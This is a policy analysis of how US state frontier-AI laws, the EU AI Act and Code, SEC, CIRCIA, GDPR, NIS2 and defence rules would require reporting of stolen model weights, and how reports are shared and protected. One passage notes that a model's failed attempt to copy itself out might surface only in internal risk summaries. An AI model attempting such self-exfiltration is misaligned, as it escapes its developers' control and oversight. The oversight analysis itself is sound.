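If stolen weights cause a patient's death in 2027, the developer may have to report to five authorities: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois, and the European Commission's AI Office. The American reports can be a few sentences long, and only the AI Office has a clear power under its jurisdiction's AI law to demand more details. None of the five has to warn other developers whom the same thieves might target.

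### The authorities and their powers

OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, but OES may choose not to review those reports. If a hospital finds a frontier model's name in an attacker's files and tells OES, OES might connect the attack with a developer's report. But it could easily miss the connection if it doesn't read the hospital's message.

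If a developer's report is vague, OES can ask for more, but the reporting section in AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not expressly let it require an answer. OES could pass the report to the state's attorney general, who can issue investigative subpoenas under general California law. That would be a slow way to learn a technical detail, such as which login software an intruder exploited, and it would make the question part of an investigation by the only official who can sue the developer under SB 53.

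Under the first version of New York's law, reports went to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Under the March 2026 rewrite, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), a change MultiState attributes to the effort to match California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, DFS has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. It should therefore know how to question a company about a break-in. Large frontier developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares.

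Each large developer must also give the office the names of three contacts. The New York State Senate text makes the first contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" but doesn't say anyone has to answer them. The office could make a rule requiring answers. It may require, among other things, "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The first comma may be a mistake, since "information-sharing plans" would be a more natural phrase. That reading would let the office require less, but the difference probably doesn't matter because the list only gives examples.

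Illinois developers must report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, a single agency, and both must review the reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, so every report goes to the official who might use it against the developer. That could speed up an investigation, but Wei and Heim found that few systems successfully combine learning and punishment. In New York, the office only has to consider sending a report to the attorney general.

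In the EU, providers report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies when national authorities need a report. Weight theft mainly concerns the model, which the AI Office supervises, so reporting to that office should normally be enough. But if an intruder altered the weights of a model used in a medical device, and the device then harmed a patient in Spain, the Spanish authority supervising such devices would also have an obvious interest.

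The AI Office has much stronger powers to follow up. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information and obtain access to models, as the Future of Life Institute notes. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, and it has already sent information requests this year. A developer that sends the AI Office a short, vague report should expect follow-up questions.

### What a report must contain

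All three states prescribe a form with four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. In the hospital example, the following would probably be enough:

> In March, an intruder copied the weights of one of our models. In October, criminals used the copy to attack a hospital, and a patient died as a result. The theft was not associated with internal use of the model.

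This report doesn't identify the model, explain how the intruder got in or say whether the weakness still exists. The link between the theft and the death is the hardest part to write, because the developer has to explain why the incident qualifies. The states therefore require some legal analysis but almost no technical analysis.

The item on internal use will sometimes be hard to answer. If an intruder steals weights by taking over an AI coding agent that the developer's staff use and that has permission to read the weight store, the theft is clearly associated with internal use. The connection is much weaker if the intruder steals an unreleased model that staff happen to use every day. The Illinois General Assembly may have made the item optional by accident. It required the state's form to include all four items, but left internal use out of a separate list of what a developer's disclosure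 "shall include".

The EU's November 2025 template is much more detailed. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. Digital Policy Alert notes that its fields follow the Code, and act legal lists the nine items the Code requires.

| Information | State forms | EU Code and template |
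|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end dates, or best estimates |
| Reasons the event qualifies | Yes | No separate item |
| Link to internal use | Yes | No separate item |
| Which model was involved | Not required | Required |
| Harm and victims | Only as needed to show that the event qualifies | Required |
| How it happened | Short statement | Chain of events, followed by a root cause analysis |
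| Available evidence | Not required | Description of material showing the model's involvement |
| Developer's response and advice to officials | Not required | Required |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | Not required | Required, but not in the first report |

A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to follow its list. If a theft is reportable only under the Act, the company could report it in its own format, and the AI Office could ask for anything the report left out.

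The EU items suit a report about a harmful chatbot better than one about a stolen file. At first, the only victim of a theft may be the developer. None of the items specifically covers how much of the file the intruder took, whether it was encrypted or whether the intruder also has the key. A developer could put all of this under the chain of events, but one that wanted to reveal as little as possible could leave some of it out. An official reading the report would also want to know whether the stolen version had any safeguards.

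Arnold and Llerena list questions that public accounts of the Hugging Face attack left open, and several apply equally to stolen weights, including how the developer detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar events should have alerted it earlier, and how quickly it told the people affected. Arnold and Llerena don't expect a form to cover everything, since officials often won't know which details they need until after an incident, so they recommend giving agencies investigative powers.

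A short first report with follow-up questions is more practical than a very long form, because the useful questions depend on the earlier answers. If the intruder used a stolen password, officials need to know whose it was and where else that person used it. If an employee carried out a hard drive, those questions are irrelevant. A short first report works well if officials can demand more answers, so SB 53's lack of follow-up powers is a bigger weakness than the shortness of its form.

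Confidentiality is a poor reason to omit details from an EU report, because the Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows redactions only as far as other EU law requires them. Data protection law might require a developer to remove an employee's name, but no law requires a company to hide its own trade secrets from its regulator. The Code also ties the level of detail to the severity of the incident, so a report on the theft of a leading model should be detailed.

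Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years. If a thief takes an encrypted file in 2027 and someone steals the key in 2030, the AI Office should still be able to ask about the first theft. SB 53 also has a five-year rule, but it covers passages developers redact from published documents, not evidence about incidents, so a state official who obtained a subpoena two years after a theft might find that the developer had already deleted the logs.

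### Requests from journalists and the public

The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist can't force an agency to hand one over. But the exemptions don't by themselves forbid the agency from publishing information about the incident.

The protection is less certain once a copy leaves the agency. California's Public Records Act doesn't apply to the state Legislature, which has its own open records law with its own exceptions. New York's drafters were more careful, and a report that the DFS office sends to another government body remains exempt under the state's freedom of information law. But no state can decide how a federal agency handles its copy. The FBI would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, and would probably refuse to release the report under that law's exceptions for confidential business information and some law enforcement records.

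The EU relies on a duty of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds public and national security interests to what they must protect. The duty should cover an outside expert whom the AI Office hires to examine a theft.

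People in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under a general access law from 2001, which lets it withhold them to protect security, commercial interests and investigations. The AI Office would very likely refuse to release an explanation of how a thief reached a developer's weights. It would have a weaker case for withholding the number of thefts developers reported in a year.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Publication can expose a company to competitors and attackers, while a regulator receives the information under strict legal duties. For incidents, though, Article 55 requires developers to report to the regulator, and Article 78 limits what officials may do with the information. A developer therefore can't use Article 78 as a reason to withhold a report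 from the AI Office. Other developers also need some of this information, but sharing it with them is neither publication nor disclosure to a regulator.

### Sharing with other governments

Each authority can pass reports on, but to different recipients and with different safeguards.

| Regime | Possible further recipients | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security |
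| New York | Other governmental entities | The office may consider the same risks, at its discretion |
| Illinois | General Assembly, Governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Same as California |
| EU | National authorities in the EU, and regulators outside it | Article 78; outside regulators need a confidentiality arrangement |

Officials in California and Illinois have to weigh the risks of sharing a report, but they don't have to withhold it if the risks are high. They also don't have to ask the developer first or tell it who received the report. A developer worried about this can protect itself only by leaving out sensitive details, which is easy because the state forms are short.

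The California and Illinois lists don't mention other states. "Appropriate state agencies" most naturally means agencies of the same state, so OES may be unable to forward a report to New York. New York's wording is broad enough to include OES and perhaps a foreign regulator. The New York law's sponsor presents this openness as an advantage over California's law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists expanded access to incident reports among the additional protections.

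The sharing provisions in California and Illinois cover incident reports but not the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers file. This could hide early signs of self-exfiltration, because a model's failed attempt to copy itself out might appear only in a summary. Officials in both states must also limit access to people with a specific need to know, which suggests that they shouldn't share the summaries, although the laws arguably don't forbid it.

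Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing, because reports about internal use are probably among the most likely to contain information relevant to national security. They argue that the federal government will often have to lead the response to national security risks, since states lack the resources and expertise. New York lets its office share both kinds of document, and California and Illinois could copy that rule without requiring developers to report anything new.

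If a major theft of model weights in California injures nobody, the EU's AI Office might know about it months before any American official does, unless intelligence agencies discover it themselves or the developer calls the FBI.

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and EU countries may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that setting up a shared information system with the United States would still have upfront costs, but they considered it a worthwhile investment. They also suggested the UK AI Security Institute as a source of expertise for American policymakers.

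The provision refers to "regulatory authorities", a term that fits DFS better than the FBI. It also allows an exchange only if it is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. It would be sensible to settle these questions before a theft, because negotiating a confidentiality agreement could easily take longer than the thief needs to break into a second laboratory.

### Secure storage and early warnings

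A report is more likely to help another intruder when an agency stores many reports together. In a close precedent from January 2024, intruders broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, where chemical plants had filed their security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had copied the data, but it warned the companies that the intruders might have accessed it.

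Each additional authority that holds a report increases the risk of a breach. If five authorities each have a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 percent. With ten authorities, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and real chances aren't fully independent because agencies often use the same software, but the calculation shows why officials should be selective about sending out full reports.

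A thief would gain little from the three-sentence state report above and much more from an EU root cause analysis, which generally also has stronger legal protection. Article 78 requires authorities to secure the information they hold and delete it when they no longer need it. California requires precautions against unauthorized access to reports related to internal use, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. None of the three states' reporting sections sets an equivalent standard for reports of ordinary theft by an outsider. General state security policies presumably apply, but the legislatures could have removed the doubt by requiring the same precautions for all incident reports.

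Keeping a report completely secret can also leave other developers exposed to the same attack. Suppose four developers use the same login software, and a thief exploits a flaw in it to take the first developer's weights. The first developer reports this to the AI Office, which files the report securely and tells nobody. If the thief attacks one developer a month, the other three could lose their weights within three months, even though the AI Office already had the information that would have protected them.

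The AI Office could avoid this by sending the other developers a warning instead of the report. The warning would need to name the software and describe the signs of an intrusion, such as the addresses of the thief's servers. It could leave out the victim's name, the model's name and whether a copy got out. It could still leak and alert the thief, and the police might occasionally want a short delay to watch what the thief does. But if other developers are exposed to the same flaw, fixing it quickly will usually matter more.

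The AI Act appears to allow this, because Article 78(4), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, preserves the authorities' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". The state laws are less clear. The California and Illinois lists of further recipients don't include companies, but those lists cover sending reports, not writing a separate warning. OES already has a cybersecurity center whose work includes sharing information about threats.

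OES would have another reason to write its own warning rather than forward the report to another AI company. Under California's general public records law, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public usually can't withhold it from others, and the company would probably count as a member of the public.

Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. An express power would be better than one inferred from what the statutes leave out, because a cautious official who isn't sure what the law allows will probably do nothing. Legislators could go further and require the agency to decide within a few days of each report whether anyone else needs a warning.

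They also argue that much of the discussion should be public. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked useful questions. Public scrutiny of a weight theft could also be valuable, especially if the developer had claimed that its security could stop that kind of attacker. Publishing the method immediately would be reckless if other companies still had the same weakness. That risk mostly disappears once those companies have fixed it, yet none of the state exemptions has an end date. Requiring officials to reconsider secrecy after a year or two would protect the investigation without hiding the event forever.

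### The annual summaries

The states will inform the public about critical safety incidents mainly through annual reports of "anonymized and aggregated" information. California's duty to report begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028. Illinois must produce its first report by 1 January 2029. Each state's agency sends its report to the governor and legislators, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

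The California report covers only critical safety incidents that OES has reviewed, which leaves out most thefts of weights and, in OES's view, the attack on Hugging Face. The first report could therefore show no incidents, even though AI models broke into another company that year. A reader couldn't tell whether nobody had stolen any weights, nobody had been hurt, or a developer had failed to report.

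California's attorney general must produce a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, also starting in 2027. If a company hid a theft and an employee reported it, the only official record might be a number in that summary.

In New York and Illinois, the agency's report must also cover any information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any recommended changes to the law. An official who had learned of several harmless thefts could use the report to describe the problem in general terms and propose removing the injury condition. California's review is narrower. Its Department of Technology must advise each year on the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of frontier developer, but it isn't required to advise on the definition of a critical safety incident.

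Real anonymity is nearly impossible with so few companies. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the Illinois General Assembly's text provides for a similar list, so readers will know most of the candidates. Each fact that applies to half of them cuts the number in half. To identify one company among N, a reader needs about

log₂ N

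such facts. For eight companies that is three. The summary might reveal that the victim rents its computers from a cloud company, publishes some of its models and had released a new one that spring, which could be enough. Identifying one person among California's 39 million residents in the same way would take about 25 facts, so methods that work for health statistics don't transfer well to frontier developers.

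The injury condition makes this worse, because a death caused by a stolen AI model would probably be international news. Each of the other developers also knows that it wasn't the victim, so it has one fewer company to consider.

Agencies that publish statistics often suppress small numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts below ten in its public database of deaths. If OES applied that rule to stolen weights, it would probably publish nothing for many years. A more useful summary would give the number of incidents and describe the lessons without dates or technical details about the model. It could combine several years, though it would then be out of date. OES could also ask a developer whether it minds being identifiable, since a company has little anonymity left if the news has already reported that its weights were stolen.

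The AI Act doesn't require an equivalent annual summary of incidents involving general-purpose models. Under the Code, signatories publish shortened versions of their Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would undermine security or reveal sensitive commercial information. A theft could lead a developer to update one of these documents, but the published version might contain only a revised description of the developer's security, with no explanation of the change.

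## Overlap with general cyber incident reporting

Suppose an intruder copies only the weights of an unreleased frontier model, without taking customer data or disrupting any service. As of early December 2026, general cyber reporting laws would probably not require a privately owned American developer to report the theft to any US authority. A publicly traded company must tell investors if the theft is material, and a federal rule under White House review would probably require most large developers to report it to CISA within 72 hours. In Europe, the NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, may already require developers that count as cloud providers to report it.

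### What a public company owes its investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its cybersecurity rule, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023), to standardize what public companies disclose about cyber risks and incidents. The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely impact on the company.

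The SEC's definition of an incident fits weight theft well. It covers an unauthorized event on a system the company owns or uses if the event jeopardizes the confidentiality of information on that system. An incident can qualify even if it exposes no personal data, causes no outage, or happens on rented cloud machines.

Disclosure depends on whether the theft is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In an earlier example, a leak cut a model's commercial value by $300 million. That loss would be less than 0.1 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion, but 3 percent of revenue for a specialized developer with revenue of $10 billion. Alphabet could therefore reasonably stay silent about a theft that a smaller listed company would have to disclose.

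The SEC also expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness, so percentages alone don't determine whether an incident is material. Investors in Alphabet and Meta care a great deal whether the companies' enormous spending on AI will pay off. If a rival obtained either company's next flagship model, the incident could well be material before anyone could measure the loss, though the theft of a small research prototype probably wouldn't be.

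The four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but the decision could still take weeks if nobody knows who has the copied weights.

The closest precedent is probably the 2025 theft of some of the source code of F5, a maker of networking products. F5 learned in August that hackers working for a foreign government had broken into its systems. It disclosed the theft under Item 1.05 on 15 October, 67 days after it discovered the intrusion. It could wait that long partly because the Justice Department had approved a delay.

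Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* mentions the provision for delaying disclosure of a cybersecurity incident. For a company to qualify, the US Attorney General must tell the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the second can add another 30. In extraordinary national security cases, the Attorney General can add 60 more, for a total of 120, after which only the SEC can extend the delay. The theft of a frontier model would be a strong candidate for a delay, since a public filing could show the thief how much the developer had discovered. Companies normally request a delay through the FBI, so the government would learn of the theft before the public did.

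A company can also disclose an incident voluntarily, under Item 8.01 of the same form, when it hasn't found the incident material. Upbound Group did this in 2026 and promised to reassess, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data vendor sec-api.io. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that companies increasingly use this option for incidents they don't consider material. Alphabet could use it for a theft that mattered to the public but had little effect on its finances, though the rule wouldn't require it to.

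The SEC may rescind Item 1.05. Several financial trade groups asked it to do so in April 2026, arguing in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that older disclosure rules deal adequately with material incidents. Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in June.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and their listed partners

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement for a Nasdaq listing. The statement was not yet effective that day. The duty to file Form 8-K begins when the registration becomes effective, so the filing alone didn't make Anthropic subject to Item 1.05. OpenAI still appears to be privately held, which would also leave it outside the rule.

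But a company preparing to sell shares can't safely hide a major theft. Its prospectus must not omit material facts, and investors can sue if it does. If someone stole Anthropic's next flagship model before the sale, the company would have to consider amending the prospectus. A general warning that hackers might steal its weights could mislead investors if hackers had already done so. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet on a similar theory, because it had described a risk to its business without revealing that it had already found a security flaw in its Google+ social network.

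Listed cloud companies that host AI models may have their own duty to disclose a theft of weights. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and run its models in their data centers, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. If an intruder took Anthropic's weights from Amazon's machines, Amazon would need to decide whether the incident was material to its own investors. Amazon might then have to file a public report even if Anthropic did not, but Amazon is so large that it could easily conclude the theft was not material.

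### CIRCIA and the unfinished federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe an incident occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. These requirements don't take effect until a rule defines who must report and what they must report.

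CISA proposed that rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The White House review can take up to 90 days, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026), so it could last until about 30 December. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so this one is unlikely to bind AI developers before 2027.

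The government has not published the final text. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it remains unclear how far CISA changed the 2024 proposal, and lists the companies and incidents covered among the issues to watch. The proposal is therefore only a guide to what developers may face.

Weight theft would almost certainly be a type of incident the proposal covers. One of its four triggers is a substantial loss of confidentiality, and CISA said that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify. The proposal requires an actual impact, much as the state AI laws require an actual injury, but here the loss of secrecy is itself the impact, so the theft would count even if nobody had used the stolen model.

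Insider theft would count as well. CISA's examples include someone taking sensitive data without permission on a flash drive or through an online storage account. That closely matches Linwei Ding's theft of Google documents, an incident that neither the state AI laws nor the EU's Code of Practice would cover. A general cyber rule can cover secrets about chips and training methods because it doesn't depend on the kind of data taken.

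The proposal mostly excludes failed attacks, so a company has nothing to report if a firewall stops an intruder before any serious impact. But even brief access to privileged credentials could be a substantial loss of confidentiality, so an intruder who took over an administrator's account and failed only to get into the weight store might still trigger a report. The proposal also excludes authorized security testing, such as research that follows the published rules of a bug bounty program. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules of its program, so that exclusion might not apply to an intrusion like Cathedral's.

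Whether AI developers are covered is less certain, because the proposal doesn't name them. A company in any of 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. One of these sectors is information technology, which seems to include large companies that sell access to AI models over the internet. A developer of any size would also be covered if it knowingly supplied information technology to the federal government or had to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

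The final rule could be narrower. Fein and colleagues report that many participants at CISA's public meetings in June wanted to drop the size test. Without that test, the rule would probably still cover the largest developers because they sell to the federal government, but it might not cover a startup that had trained a frontier model and had no federal customers. It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to companies outside the United States, such as Mistral.

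Until the rule takes effect, a developer can report a theft to CISA voluntarily. Mascellino notes that a federal program can protect the information from disclosure. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider.

### Personal data laws and what a model remembers

Every US state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. California's law covers information such as a name combined with a Social Security number. Since January 2026, companies there have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected, and they must also notify the attorney general if more than 500 people are affected. Stealing a model without exposing such information isn't reportable under these laws, however dangerous the model is.

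The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person. A company must notify its data protection authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

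People can sometimes recover personal data that a model memorized in training. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to output a real person's name, address and phone number from its training data. Someone with stolen weights could try this as often as they liked.

European authorities disagree about whether model weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, because they keep only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, a theft of weights alone isn't a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter position that December. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data is insignificant,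 which authorities must judge case by case.

The Board's approach seems more convincing because it depends on what a thief can extract from the file. A developer could use earlier tests for memorized data to decide whether a theft was reportable, but would struggle to decide within 72 hours without them. The GDPR requires no report when the stolen model is unreleased and holds no recoverable personal data, as in the example.

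Data protection authorities are a poor substitute for AI regulators here, because a company could fully report whose personal data was in the file without mentioning that the model is very good at attacking hospitals.

State privacy and consumer laws have been more useful for investigating incidents that are already public. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a letter that 15 state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. They told the company to preserve its records and said it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California's did so on 30 September. These investigative powers can reveal a lot once officials know what to ask about, but they don't require a company to report a theft that isn't yet public.

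### NIS2 and stolen trade secrets

The NIS2 Directive requires medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors to report significant cyber incidents to national authorities. The list doesn't include AI developers as such, but it includes cloud computing services, data centers, search engines and social networks, so the directive covers some of Google's and Meta's businesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. The directive treats cloud computing as remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals mention software delivered as a service. A company that runs models on shared servers and charges customers for access arguably provides a cloud computing service. A regulator would probably not be persuaded by the argument that the company's customers buy answers rather than computing resources, because most providers of online software could argue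 the same.

A covered organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due one month after that notification. The first two deadlines are shorter than the five days the Code allows for reporting a theft of weights.

The general definition of a significant incident focuses on disrupted services, financial loss and damage to others, so it might not cover a theft of weights that leaves services running. But a 2024 implementing regulation sets more specific tests for cloud providers, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses. Under one of these tests, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the "exfiltration of trade secrets" belonging to the company. Unreleased weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer keeps them confidential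 and takes reasonable steps to protect them. Because the test includes incidents that could cause exfiltration, it may even cover an intruder who reached the weight store but failed to copy anything.

This test applies whether or not a company has signed the Code. Meta has not signed, and the AI Act alone probably doesn't require it to report a harmless theft of unpublished weights. It might still have to report the theft under the NIS2 directive because it operates social networks. NIS2 also has no exemption for models that a company hasn't released.

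Meta would have two reasonable objections. The directive requires reports of incidents that significantly affect "the provision of their services", and an experimental model on a separate research system may have nothing to do with Facebook or Instagram. The legal entity that provides those services in Europe may also differ from the one in California that owns the weights. A regulator could answer that the implementing regulation lists the theft of trade secrets as significant regardless of which service the secrets relate to. This argument is fairly strong when research and commercial services share systems, but much weaker when they are separate.

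The trade secret test is also limited to an organization's own secrets, so it would not apply to Amazon if an intruder took Anthropic's weights from an Amazon data center. But the implementing regulation has a separate test for cloud providers, which covers malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data connected with the cloud service. That test would probably require Amazon to report the incident.

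A directive also takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, missed the October 2024 deadline. A developer therefore has to check the law of the country with jurisdiction over it to determine what it must report.

### Defence contractors

The Defense Department's acquisition rules require contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The duty applies if an incident affects "covered defense information", the contractor's systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide support the department has designated operationally critical. Contractors must also preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days, which would be useful after a theft of weights.

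In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts don't make all of a company's weights defence information. A model built with the developer's own money for ordinary customers would normally fall outside the rule, even if soldiers also use it. A version that the developer fine-tunes on controlled military data is much more likely to be covered. A theft from a system that holds both commercial weights and controlled documents is also much more likely to be covered, because the rule protects the whole system.

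Upcoming rules will also require other federal contractors to report breaches of controlled unclassified information within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). Because these rules protect the government's information, they would cover weight theft only when a developer had mixed that information with its model or stored the two together.

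### Which reports are due for the stolen model

The table applies each law to the example theft, in which the intruder took only the weights of an unreleased model. The CIRCIA entry is based on the proposed rule.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | US public companies | A material cyber incident | 4 business days after finding it material | Yes, if material; private developers owe nothing |
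| CIRCIA | Larger companies in critical sectors, federal technology suppliers and some others | Substantial loss of confidentiality, or another serious impact | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Not yet; probably yes once the rule takes effect |
| State breach laws | Companies holding residents' personal data | Exposure of listed personal data | 30 days in California | No |
| GDPR | Organizations responsible for personal data | A personal data breach that poses a risk | 72 hours after awareness | No, unless someone could extract personal data from the weights |
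| NIS2 | Cloud providers, search engines, social networks and others | A significant incident, including theft of trade secrets | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | Probably yes for a covered company; disputable if the model was on a separate research system |
| Defence contractor rules | Contractors with covered defence information or critical support duties | An incident affecting that information, its systems or the support | 72 hours after discovery | No, unless the weights or the system were covered |

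The largest reporting gap is for a private American company with no covered defence information. The first four laws don't require it to report, and the state AI laws don't apply because nobody has been hurt. If it has signed the Code, it has promised to tell the EU's AI Office within five days. Otherwise, NIS2 may be the only law that requires it to tell anyone, and only if it counts as a cloud provider or belongs to another listed sector.

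A larger company might have to report the same theft to several authorities. A listed developer that had signed the Code, ran a cloud business and stored the weights on a covered defence system could have to report to the SEC, the Defense Department, the AI Office and a national NIS2 authority, and later to CISA. But it would not have to report to California's OES or the agencies in New York and Illinois, although their laws are specifically about frontier AI.

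### When one report can replace another

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, has a way to avoid duplicate reports. OES can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

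A developer must declare to OES that it intends to use this option. It then satisfies California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. California's attorney general could therefore enforce a federal guidance document that has no penalties of its own.

CIRCIA would be a poor candidate. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and it would probably cover thefts that injure nobody, but it wouldn't cover deaths a model caused without a cyber incident. It is also meant to protect critical infrastructure in general. A federal law written for frontier AI, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, would fit much better if it left SB 53 in force.

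The option could also leave California less informed, because the designated federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state. OES might learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to share it, and its annual public summary would then cover fewer incidents. OES could reduce this problem by arranging, before it designates a standard, to receive copies of the federal reports.

Under CIRCIA's own exception, a company can skip the report to CISA if another law, regulation or contract requires it to give substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. CISA and that agency must also have an agreement and a way to share the report. A report to OES or the AI Office cannot qualify, because neither is a federal agency.

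An SEC filing probably wouldn't qualify either. The SEC's deadline starts running only after the company decides the incident is material, and the public filing contains far less technical detail than CISA wants. The Defense Department's rule is a better match and has the same 72-hour deadline. However, Fein and colleagues point out that the proposal didn't identify any existing requirement that would satisfy the exception. The final rule may be more permissive. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying "a lot of attention" had gone into making it fit existing requirements.

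The EU's Code has no comparable exception. Its reporting commitment, in the Future of Life Institute copy, doesn't let a signatory use a report made under another law in place of its report to the AI Office. One of the recitals says that other EU laws complement the Code. Article 73 of the AI Act limits a provider's duty to report for certain high-risk systems when another EU law already imposes an equivalent duty, but nothing similar applies to general-purpose models.

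The European Commission proposed a partial solution in November 2025. Companies would submit incident reports through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would send each report to the right authorities. The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws. It would also extend the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and require companies to notify the authority only when the risk to people is high.

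The single entry point would help less with stolen weights than with ordinary breaches, because the proposal didn't include serious-incident reports under the AI Act. A signatory would use the entry point for NIS2 and still report separately to the AI Office. The proposal also gave ENISA 18 months after the law entered into force to get the system running, so it couldn't have been ready by December 2026 even if the EU had adopted the proposal immediately.

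### Are several reports worth the trouble?

Duplicate reporting is a burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a government panel that heard how one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. The same would be true of a theft of model weights. Deciding whether each legal test applies probably takes lawyers more time than writing the reports, and they must do it while engineers are still trying to find out what the intruder did.

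Extra reports can also weaken a company's legal protection. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, if another agency obtained information "solely" through a report to CISA, it generally couldn't use that information in enforcement proceedings. Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* warns that this protection may not help a company that must also report to the SEC, the Defense Department or New York's Department of Financial Services, which receives that state's frontier AI reports.

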